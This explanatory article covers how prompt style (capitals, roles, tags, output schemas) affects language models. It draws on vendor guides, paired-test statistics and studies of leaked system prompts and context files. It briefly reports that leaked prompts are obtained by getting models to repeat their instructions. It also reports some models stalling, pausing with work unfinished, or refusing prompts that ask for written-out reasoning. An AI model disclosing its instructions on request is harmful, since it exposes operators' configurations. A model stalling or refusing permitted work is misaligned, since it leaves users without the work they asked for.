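# How people write prompts for language models: official advice, emphatic wording and strict output schemas

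## What a prompt is, and why its style can change the answer

A prompt is all the text that a large language model receives before it answers. The user's question is often the smallest part. An application's developer usually adds a system prompt, which gives standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. The application may also add documents, earlier messages and descriptions of tools such as a web search.

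Some people put words such as "MUST" and "NEVER" in capitals when they write prompts. Some open by giving the model a role, or divide the text into tagged sections. Developers who pass the answer on to another program often attach an output schema, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that the answer must have. These habits are part of prompt style, which is the wording and layout of a request, as distinct from its content. AI companies recommend some of them in their guides and have reversed their advice on others. Experiments have to test whether style has an effect of its own, but the way the models work gives some reason to expect that it can.

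### Tokens and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. UVA RC's *Terminology* puts 100 tokens at roughly 75 words, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives about 3.5 English characters per token. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split rarer words into several pieces. Anthropic's *tokens and embeddings* lesson gives the example of a 100-character web address, which takes up more tokens than a 100-character sentence. Most tokenizers preserve case, so "must" and "MUST" reach the model as different tokens. Line breaks, asterisks and angle brackets also arrive as tokens, because the model has no separate channel for formatting.

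The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The most likely token is nearly always picked at low temperatures, but less often as the temperature rises. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. *GPT-ology*, a paper for cognitive scientists, treats this variation as something to measure, much as psychologists sample from people (*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024)).

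Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee consistent answers. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used that setting to ask two OpenAI models each of 198 hard science questions 100 times, and still got inconsistent answers to many of them. Some newer models no longer offer the setting. Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

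### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Developers send a model a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. A chat template, which is formatting code that comes with the model, joins the messages into one sequence, with special marker tokens between them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

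OpenAI's documentation for harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, includes one complete prompt. It starts with a system message that gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date and a reasoning level of "high". The developer's message comes next, with a single instruction to respond in riddles under the heading "Instructions" and two function definitions in code under "Tools", one with a comment on how to write a location. The prompt ends with the user's question about the weather in San Francisco and the marker for the assistant's turn. The user typed seven of the roughly one hundred words. The tool definitions are also text, so their wording is part of the prompt too.

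### Why a continuer of text responds to style

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. Training favors using anything in the earlier text that improves the prediction, including its style. A page that opens with numbered clauses and "the contractor shall" continues differently from a forum post about the same leaking roof. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a prompt as conditioning a probability distribution, since it fixes the beginning of a document and the answer is a likely continuation. Even a base model, which has had only pre-training, can therefore serve as a crude assistant. In 2021, researchers did this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

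In the next stage, instruction training, developers run the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. After this, the model normally answers a bare question without sample conversations. One would expect wording to matter less too, since the training dialogues phrase similar requests in many ways.

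Reasoning training usually rewards correct final answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. It produces a reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before its visible answer. In the newest Claude models this working is always on, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. A reasoning model may therefore restate a badly worded rule before answering, but it could equally spend too much of its working on the rule.

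It is unclear how far the pre-training picture still holds after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and leaves the underlying prediction mechanism in place. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary of their work, concedes that the account may fit models with longer and more intensive post-training less well. The account does fit at least one piece of advice in Anthropic's prompting guide, that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer.

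Markdown is a light markup for headings, bold type and lists. XML tags mark where a piece of text begins and ends, and JSON is a data format for programs. Here is the same fact in each:

```
Markdown:   **Category:** billing
XML tags:   <category>billing</category>
JSON:       {"category": "billing"}
```

### One request in five styles

Suppose an online shop sorts incoming email into four categories: billing, delivery, returns and other. One customer writes, "My parcel came two weeks late and you still charged me for express delivery. I want that fee back." The shop's developer could write the request to the language model in any of these ways, with the email at the end.

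(a) A plain sentence:

```
Sort the customer email below into one of four categories: billing,
delivery, returns or other. Reply with the category only.
```

(b) An emphatic rule list:

```
CRITICAL RULES
1. You MUST sort the customer email below into EXACTLY ONE category.
2. The ONLY allowed categories are billing, delivery, returns and other.
3. NEVER reply with anything except the category.
```

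(c) A role with instructions:

```
You are an experienced customer service agent. Sort the customer email
below into one of four categories: billing, delivery, returns or other.
Reply with the category only.
```

(d) Tagged sections:

```
<task>Sort the customer email into one category.</task>
<categories>billing, delivery, returns, other</categories>
<output>Reply with the category only.</output>
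<email>...</email>
```

(e) A plain request with an output schema, which the developer sends alongside it:

```
Sort the customer email below into one of four categories: billing,
delivery, returns or other.

{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"category": {"type": "string",
   "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "other"]}},
 "required": ["category"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The task, categories and email are the same in every version. The rule list adds capitals, numbering and a prohibition, but the plain sentence already includes every limit in it. The role adds seven words that contain no information about how to sort. The tags label the parts and barely change the wording, and marking where the email starts and ends could help if a customer writes something that reads like an instruction.

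The schema changes more than the other prompts do. The answer comes back as a JSON object instead of a single word, and software can enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it. With any of the other four prompts, the model could still answer "refund". For sorting tasks like this one, Anthropic's guide recommends a schema or a tool with a fixed list of valid labels.

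None of the five makes clear how to classify this email, which concerns both a late delivery and a charge. Adding "If the customer wants money back, choose billing" would make it clear. But that sentence adds content, so if only the emphatic version included it, comparing that version with the plain one would not test the effect of capitals alone.

This is common in real prompts because they mix styles. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a prompt similar to the shop's, for labelling product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. It has a role, two rules under a Markdown heading, and three worked examples in tags. If it worked better than a plain sentence, the improvement might come entirely from the examples.

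### Comparing two styles fairly

Say the developer wants to know whether the tagged version sorts better than the plain one. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* calls for a definition of success and a way to test it before improving a prompt. The shop therefore needs a set of emails with known correct categories, one fixed version of the model, and one scoring rule. If the scoring program accepts only the bare word "billing", it will count "Category: Billing" as a sorting mistake even when the model chose the right category.

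Both prompts should get the same emails. Some emails are hard under any wording, and with two different sets the luck of the draw ends up in the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question wherever practicable. The gain comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two prompts succeed and fail on the same emails, the larger the last term, and the less noise remains.

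Now suppose the set has 50 emails and the results come out like this:

| | Tagged right | Tagged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain right** | 37 | 3 |
| **Plain wrong** | 5 | 5 |

The plain prompt gets 40 of the 50 emails right (80%) and the tagged prompt gets 42 (84%), a gap of two emails, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers, ignores the 42 emails on which the prompts agree and compares them on the other eight, where the tagged prompt is right on five and the plain prompt on three. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 73% of the time. Even if the prompts disagreed on only two emails and the tagged prompt got both right, the result would be as likely as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. To get below the conventional 5% threshold, the tagged prompt would need to be right on at least six emails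 that the plain prompt got wrong, even with no losses in the other direction, which is a gap of 12 points on 50 emails.

Gaps larger than 4 points can also be statistically insignificant. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a 14.3-point gap between two models on a small set of German questions, with a p-value of 0.39.

A rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) can help estimate how many emails are enough to compare two prompts. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. At 80% accuracy, a 4-point gap then needs about 380 questions to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two prompts for one model probably agree more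 often than two models do, which would lower that number. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formulas usually give error bars that are much too small on small question sets.

Repeated runs reduce a different part of the noise. Wang splits the total into prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces the first but not the second, because a hundred runs on 50 emails still test only those 50 emails. Repeated runs are still worthwhile, since prediction noise is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models have to differ by 11 points before the gap is significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging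 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated testing also reveals effects that cancel out across questions. Meincke and colleagues compared a polite opening with a commanding one. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points in one direction on one question and by 63 points in the other direction on another, but there was no reliable difference across the whole set. Someone who tested only one question could have concluded that either opening was better, depending on the question.

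Extra length alone can also hurt a model's performance, and the emphatic rule list above is one and a half times as long as the plain sentence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put blank space between a problem and its question, and accuracy generally fell, even where models could recite the problem word for word. They added thousands of tokens, far more than any rule list about emails would. But *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens of distracting text may be enough to shorten the hidden reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 18% on average.

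The standard control for length is another prompt that pads the plain request with neutral text until it is as long as the prompt being compared. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) used such padding in a study of whether false text misleads models that read images. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with neutral paragraphs but fell much further with a single persuasive paragraph of false text, so length did not explain the drop. Neutral padding is hard to write. The placeholder in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation, which is itself an instruction.

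Five styles also make ten possible pairs. If style made no difference, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. Tests on shared emails are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the risk of a false positive remains. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses it by fitting a single statistical model to all the conditions at once. A simpler precaution is to run the plain prompt twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model. If the shop's two plain runs differ by 4 points, the tagged version's 4-point gain is weak evidence that the tags helped.

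## What the official guides advise, and how the advice changed

Companies that make language models publish guides to prompting them, and rewrite the guides as new models come out. A guide is good evidence of what a company recommends for the models it names, but weaker evidence that the recommendation works, because guides seldom include test results. It is weaker still as evidence that the recommendation works on another company's models. Anthropic tells readers to treat any technique described for a named model as measured on that model, and to re-check it before using it on another. The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* address behavior seen in one model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI asks developers to evaluate them on the model they use.

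Since 2023 the advice has moved from stock phrases in capitals towards plain statements of what the developer wants and why. But the companies' own sample prompts still contain many words in capitals, and some of the advice has changed direction more than once.

### The 26 principles of 2023

Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023), researchers at a university in Abu Dhabi, gave the emphatic style an early endorsement in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, which lists 26 principles for writing prompts. They recommend including the phrases "You MUST" and "You will be penalized", offering the model a tip for a better solution, and repeating a particular word several times. Users who want concise answers can drop "please" and "thank you". Most of the principles are more conventional, such as naming the audience, giving examples, assigning a role, separating the parts of the prompt with delimiters,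 splitting a complex task into simpler prompts, and writing "do" instead of "don't". The principles are not always consistent. One says to drop "I would like to" along with other courtesies, but the sample phrase for another begins "From now on, I would like you to ask me questions".

For each principle, Bsharat and colleagues asked the models 20 questions with and without the principle applied. They used seven models: four LLaMA models from Meta with 7 or 13 billion parameters, a LLaMA-2 chat model with 70 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model answered each question once, and human raters judged the answers. GPT-4's answers improved by an average of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy.

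Those figures are hard to interpret. With only one answer per question, sampling noise is not averaged out. The paired test requires at least six gains and no losses, which with 20 questions is a gap of 30 points for a single principle. The quality figure is also ambiguous. Bsharat and colleagues define it as the percentage increase in response quality, but they describe one high-scoring principle as having improved every question, which suggests that the figure may be the share of questions with better answers. If so, GPT-4 gave a better answer to a little over half of them, and the number of answers that got worse would matter a great deal. In describing their method, they do not say whether the raters knew which prompt had produced which answer.

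Several of the published examples also change what the prompt asks for, as the refund rule would in the online shop's prompt. To illustrate the principle about avoiding bias, the authors ask GPT-4 for a short paragraph on climate change, then ask again with a request for "differing viewpoints". GPT-4 adds some, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wanted. In another example, LLaMA-2-7B miscounts the words in "She plays football". The authors then give it four sentences with the correct counts, including "Reem plays basketball" with the answer 3, and it correctly counts the words in "He plays football".

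The paper reports that the principles generally all helped at every model size, and that accuracy improved more in larger models. The companies eventually advised something close to the opposite of what that trend suggested in 2023. Taken at face value, it implied that "You MUST" would become more useful with each new generation.

### OpenAI's advice from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6

By April 2025, OpenAI was telling developers to start without capitals. *Using GPT-4.1* lists remedies for a prompt that isn't working and puts capitals, bribes and tips last. It advises developers to look first for conflicting, underspecified or wrong instructions, and then to add examples. It says capitals and incentives are "generally not necessary" and warns that if a prompt already has them, GPT-4.1 could follow the emphasized instruction too strictly. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than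 earlier models, which tended to infer what the user meant, so one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct it.

A rule can be too strict even when it isn't written in capitals. OpenAI's example is a prompt that says the model must call a tool before responding to the user. A model that lacks the necessary information may then invent the tool's inputs or leave them empty. OpenAI suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to ask the user for whatever is missing.

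The guide's main sample prompt, for an agent that fixes software bugs, is emphatic. It includes "You MUST iterate", "NEVER end your turn" and a whole sentence in capitals telling the agent that the problem can be solved without the internet. OpenAI used this prompt to get its best GPT-4.1 score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source projects. It also reports that three reminders, to keep going, to use tools instead of guessing and to plan, raised its internal score by close to 20%. Two of the three contain capitals, but OpenAI reports no run with the same sentences in lower case, so the whole gain could come from the content of the reminders rather than the capitals.

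For GPT-5.1, OpenAI mainly advised developers to be clear and to check for conflicting instructions. The larger change came with OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, which recommends "outcome-first" prompts. In these, the developer describes the result, the conditions for success, the limits and the available evidence, and lets the model choose how to reach the result. In OpenAI's example of a customer service agent, the discouraged prompt lists steps such as inspecting A, then inspecting B, then comparing every field, then thinking through every exception. The preferred prompt gives the agent the goal of resolving the customer's issue and defines success as basing the decision on the policy and account data, completing any allowed action before replying, and asking for the smallest missing field if evidence is lacking.

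OpenAI also advises developers to keep "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields, and to write decision rules for matters of judgment. One such rule, for web search, is to search again only if the first results do not answer the question, a required fact is missing, or some other listed condition holds. In the shop's prompt, "Reply with the category only" is an invariant, because the shop's software cannot use anything else. How to sort an email about both a late parcel and a charge is a matter of judgment, and adding "MUST" does not settle which category to choose.

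OpenAI recommends shorter prompts for GPT-5.5. It explains that older prompts spelled out the process because older models tended to stray from the task, and that the same text can add noise or make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. It therefore suggests starting again from the smallest prompt that still works and moving any output schema out of the prompt text. However, one of its sample lines for coding agents still prescribes a step, beginning "You must always start with an intermediary update".

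Advice about persistence is the clearest example of advice that depends on the model. The GPT-4.1 prompt tells the agent to continue until it has solved the problem, because that model tended to hand control back too early. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests telling the model to use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls and to stop once it can answer. For GPT-6, OpenAI again recommends that the model "bias towards action" and persist until the goal is complete, because GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question.

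The advice on testing changed in a similar way. The GPT-4.1 prompt calls insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" and tells the agent to test its code many times. GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes too much, so OpenAI supplies a prompt telling it not to write tests for minor, reversible ones. A developer who reused the GPT-4.1 instruction with GPT-6 Astra would encourage more of this unnecessary testing.

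OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better but is also more sensitive to everything else in its context, including context files such as AGENTS.md or a skill file, which hold standing instructions for a coding agent. The company strongly recommends auditing these files, because an unclear line in a forgotten one may cause the model to pause and leave work unfinished. It also offers a prompt that has the model identify the file and quote the line responsible.

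### Templates

Many people learn prompting through templates, some named with acronyms. CO-STAR, one of the best known, stands for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response. OpenAI's guides also include templates, with headings for the developer to fill in. The table compares CO-STAR with the template for GPT-4.1 and the later one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*.

| What the part covers | CO-STAR | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
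|---|---|---|---|
| The model's role | – | Role and Objective | Role |
| The task | Objective | Role and Objective | Goal |
| Background | Context | Context | Role |
| Manner of writing | Style, Tone, Audience | Instructions | Personality, Output |
| Rules | – | Instructions | Constraints |
| How to work | – | Reasoning Steps, final prompt to think step by step | – |
| Worked examples | – | Examples | – |
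| Form of the answer | Response | Output Format | Output |
| When the work is done | – | – | Success criteria, Stop rules |

Half of CO-STAR's elements (style, tone and audience) concern the manner of writing, which is useful for a letter or an advertisement but not for the shop's one-word answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 template omits the sections for reasoning steps and examples found in its GPT-4.1 template, and adds sections on when to stop. This is partly because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and would write out its working only if prompted to think step by step, whereas GPT-5.5 does its working by default.

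All three templates are mostly reminders of what to include. A developer who fills in "Success criteria" for the first time has to decide what counts as success, and any improvement may come from that decision rather than from the heading.

### Anthropic on overtriggering and giving reasons

In August 2025, Anthropic still recommended encouraging the model. Its guide to prompting the Claude 4 models included this sample prompt for designing web pages: "Don't hold back. Give it your all." The October version, which covered Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept that line and had no general warning against forceful wording.

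In its current guide, Anthropic explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Developers had written forceful instructions because older models didn't use their tools often enough. With the same instructions, the newer models may overtrigger, meaning they do something, such as call a tool, more often than the task needs. Anthropic advises replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

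Suppose the shop's assistant can look up orders, but an early model often failed to do so. The developer adds a line saying that the assistant MUST use the lookup whenever a customer mentions an order. A more responsive model might then run a lookup for a customer who only wrote to say thanks for an order that arrived on time. The customer probably wouldn't notice, but the shop would pay for the extra call.

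Anthropic's example concerns style, because it changes the emphasis and keeps the condition. In the same guide, Anthropic also attributes overtriggering to instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", which are not emphatic but are explicit requests for more tool calls. Developers who clean up an old prompt will probably change both kinds of instruction at once, so they will not be able to tell which change helped.

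That difficulty also affects the one test Anthropic has published alongside this advice. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) lists "CRITICAL: YOU MUST ALWAYS…" among the habits that lead to wordiness and extra tool calls in the newest Claude models. To test such habits, Anthropic made six faulty prompts by planting one fault at a time in a clean customer support prompt. An automated audit of the prompts then lowered the cost of running them on Opus 5.5 by 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, averaged over all six.

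None of the six faults was a phrase in capitals. The closest was "be maximally thorough", which led Opus 5 to make dozens of unneeded searches, but the model was doing what the phrase asked. Martin attributes the gain in accuracy to fixing three other faults: an outdated setting that made the system reject requests, a pair of contradictory refund rules, and an instruction to reason in a scratchpad. The test is decent evidence for removing stale instructions, but not for whether "MUST" works differently from "must".

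Anthropic also repeatedly advises giving the reason for a rule. Its example of a less effective prompt is "NEVER use ellipses". The better version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic says that Claude can generalize from the explanation. For example, telling the model that its answer will be spoken also gives it a reason to avoid tables and web addresses, which the original rule doesn't cover. The better version also drops the capitals, which shows how an explanation can make emphasis unnecessary. However, it is 25 words long instead of three, so the pair doesn't test the effect of capitals alone.

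Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* extends this advice from rules to whole requests. It advises developers to tell the model what larger task they are working on, who it is for, and what the result will make possible. Anthropic also reports that one short instruction to be brief works as well on this model as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. Skill files written for earlier models, it adds, are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse.

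The company applied the same thinking to Claude Code, its coding agent, when it cut more than 80% of the system prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) shows how the instruction on code comments changed. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew that this was sometimes wrong, for example in very complex code, but accepted it because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt asks for code that reads like the code around it, with a similar density of comments. This is harder to check than the old rule but gives the right answer in more places, provided the model has the judgment to apply it.

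In the same article, Anthropic drops the habit of repeating instructions, another of the 26 principles, though it says earlier Claude models sometimes needed the repetition. Following two more of the principles can now cause a refusal or an error. "Think step by step" was standard advice in 2023, but Claude Fable 5 may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning in the answer, and Anthropic tells developers to remove such instructions. The paper also recommended ending a prompt with the first words of the desired answer. Developers using Claude often did this by writing the start of the assistant's message themselves, but since the Claude 4.6 models this has returned an error.

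### Where the guides disagree

Anthropic's first piece of advice on formatting is to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. A few lines later, Anthropic gives a sample block for reducing Markdown, inside a tag whose name begins with "avoid". The block includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". Another sample block tells Claude that it "MUST read the file" before answering questions about code.

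The capitals may be left over from older advice, since both blocks were already in the October 2025 version, although someone has since corrected the heading symbols in the formatting block and left its capitals alone. They may also be justified, because the warning about overtriggering concerns tools, and a developer whose model keeps producing bullet points may need emphatic wording to stop it. They would still not meet OpenAI's standard for GPT-5.5, because the ban on lists has an exception for "truly discrete items", and deciding which items are discrete takes judgment. For Claude Fable 5.1, which formats less by default, Anthropic now advises removing the formatting block or replacing it with a shorter rule.

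Anthropic's best-practices page for Claude Code recommends adding emphasis, such as "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST", to the agent's context file to improve adherence. This conflicts with the tone of the main guide, but both assume that emphasis makes a model more likely to act on an instruction. OpenAI assumed the same when it warned that capitals could make GPT-4.1 too strict. On that view, emphasis helps when a model neglects a rule but hurts when the model already follows it. Neither company has published a comparison of prompts with and without capitals that would show how large the effect is.

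The advice on examples is harder to reconcile. Anthropic's main guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer an answer's format, tone and structure, and also recommends them for accuracy. But a July 2026 Anthropic article listed giving examples among the practices that no longer suit its newest models, because examples confine a model to a narrow range of options. The article is about examples of tool use, and it recommends designing the tool so that its options show how to use it. For instance, limiting each item in a to-do list to "pending", "in_progress" or "completed" hints at how to use the list.

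So both pieces of advice could be right. Three sample emails with their categories would show the shop's model exactly what to return, and the task needs no imagination. An agent exploring unfamiliar code might copy the one search it saw in an example when a different search would work better. But Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the July article, has also made the point without limiting it to tools. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, he says examples tend to constrain the new models because the models are more imaginative than the examples.

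OpenAI's GPT-6 guide departs from the advice to tell models what to do rather than what to avoid. To reduce stock phrases, OpenAI offers a prompt that bans "delve", "leverage", "it's worth noting" and other phrases, along with hyphenated adjectives and sentences of the form "X, not Y". It would be hard to do this with a positive instruction, because a description of good prose doesn't rule out particular words. But listing the banned phrases might also lead the model to use them, since OpenAI warned in the GPT-4.1 guide that models can repeat sample phrases word for word. OpenAI gives no figures on whether the list works.

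The companies' advice conflicts most directly on where to put instructions in a prompt with long documents. Anthropic recommends placing the documents near the top, above the question, instructions and any examples, and says this improves performance across all its models. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 works best with instructions both before and after the documents, and that if they appear only once, before is better than after. Both companies say they are reporting what worked on their own models, so both could be correct. If they are, a developer who moves a prompt from Claude to GPT-4.1 would need to move the instructions above the documents or repeat them there.

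## What prompts in use contain, and what happened when they were cut

Companies rarely publish the full system prompts of their products, so outsiders know them mostly from leaks. People get a model to repeat its instructions, or piece them together, and post the text online. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers 407 system prompts from 62 companies, taken from four public collections of such texts. Only 31 are official, all from Anthropic, and the rest may be incomplete or altered.

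### Leaked system prompts

Prompts average 5,630 words for chat assistants, 3,878 for coding agents and 1,368 for small assistants built into other products. In all three groups the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few very long prompts pull the averages up. One leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent has 34,900 words.

Anthropic publishes a version of its chat prompts in its release notes, so researchers can check leaked prompts against it. Patsakis and colleagues compared the official and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The official prompts average about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. For four of the five models, between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences also appear in the leak, which suggests that those leaks are fairly faithful. Most of the extra text describes tools and how to use them. Safety policy takes up about a third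 of the official prompts but only 9% of the leaked ones, so a reader who learned prompt writing from the official versions would get a poor idea of what the model receives.

Across the whole collection, a program that sorted paragraphs by their vocabulary assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, 5% to safety and 3% to the assistant's identity. The program is crude. In a check of 48 paragraphs, it agreed with the reference label on 73%, and on only four of the six it had labelled as tool text. But errors like these are too small to explain the gap between 58% and 3%. The assigned role, which comes first in many templates, makes up very little of a working prompt.

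Patsakis and colleagues also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic markers such as "CRITICAL", "NEVER" and "DO NOT". That is an average of about 12 per prompt, or one for every 350 words.

Emphatic lines concern tool use (639 lines) about 11 times as often as harmful content (56). But the prompts also contain about 11 times as much text on tools as on safety, so the emphasis may follow the amount of text. Formatting gets more emphasis relative to its length. It has 468 emphatic lines, nearly three-quarters as many as tool use, with only about a fifth as many words. Developers may insist on the right format because a wrong one is easy to notice and can break the software that reads the answer.

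Many prompts contain instructions that seem to conflict. Of the 407 files, 286 ask for both brevity and thoroughness, 116 forbid lists but also require lists, tables or Markdown, and 85 tell the model both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These counts come from keyword matches, and some of the pairs are probably compatible, since a prompt can reasonably ask for short chat replies and thorough reports.

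### Context files

Context files are easier to study than system prompts because developers keep many of them in public code repositories, which record every change. The files vary widely in size. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes a 21-line file from a Python bioinformatics library, with three sections on commands, code style and directory structure. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 12 Python projects in an experiment, and their files ran from 24 words to about 2,000, with a mean of 641. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a median of 39 separate instructions per file in a much larger sample, drawn from 1,867 repositories.

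Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, sorted 7,310 rules by topic from 83 projects whose developers use AI code editors. Most of the rules concern workflow and code formatting. The 99 developers who answered their survey said that rules about program architecture were highly important, but these make up a smaller share of the projects' rules. Formatting rules are easier to write in one line, and a developer can see at a glance when the model breaks one. The topic categories do not show how many rules used capitals.

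### How people rewrote prompts for a stronger model

Professionals write most system prompts and context files. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani and colleagues studied how ordinary people change their prompts when the model improves. They ran two online experiments with image generators, in 2023 and 2025, with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts in total.

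In the first experiment, each participant saw a target picture and tried to reproduce it. In the second, each designed a logo for an invented organisation such as a craft brewery. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to the stronger DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts, and did not tell them which. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

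People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer in the first experiment and 25% longer in the second. They also reused more of each prompt in the next one. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

To find out whether the longer prompts helped, the researchers ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. They could then split the benefit of the upgrade in two. Writing Q(model, prompts) for the quality of the images:

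total gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket is what the new model adds with unchanged prompts, and the second is what people add by adapting their prompts to it. In the copying task, similarity to the target rose by 0.0164, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The new model accounted for 51% of that and the adapted prompts for 48%. The longer prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, which apparently could not use the extra detail. In the logo task, the gain was larger, at over half a standard deviation, but the model accounted for 93% of it and the effect of the prompts was not statistically significant.

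GPT-4's silent rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the upgrade's benefit in the copying task. It often added details that the target picture didn't have. It made no significant difference for logos, which had no target picture to match.

These results can be reconciled with the companies' advice to write shorter prompts for newer models. The participants were adding facts about the picture, which the model could not learn any other way, whereas the companies mostly recommend removing instructions on how to work. A stronger model needs fewer of those instructions and may be able to use more facts. The experiment covers a single upgrade, between two image models with no memory of earlier attempts, and it does not separate one kind of rewording from another. It is evidence that prompts should change with the model, but it has little bearing on whether to use capitals.

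### Why emphatic wording spread

One explanation is that older models did skip instructions, so developers wrote them more emphatically. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their earlier models needed more forceful prompting, and some independent evidence supports this. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded every repeatable mistake that AI agents made in his personal repository over six weeks, then replayed some of the tasks. Although his rules forbade em-dashes in cover letters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 still put one in 2 of 12 letters, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 used none in six. *Cortex* (2026) tested a system that writes rules for coding agents and keeps only those with a measured benefit. The rules made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow a project's conventions far more often, but they added little for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which already followed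 most of the conventions.

So weaker models did need more correction, but whether emphasis supplied it is still conjecture, because neither study compared a rule in capitals with the same rule in lower case. Written rules also don't always work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi told his agents to stop overestimating how long simple tasks would take, but Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates of at least twice the real time in two of three runs with that rule and two of three without it.

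The best-documented explanation is that people add a rule after each failure and seldom remove one. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% of developers said they change rules mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, typically by adding a prohibition. In the project histories, however, the largest groups among 1,540 rule changes added context (29%) or elaborated on an existing rule (27%). Developers may remember the changes they made in annoyance better than the routine ones. The histories may also understate corrections, since commit messages seldom explain what went wrong.

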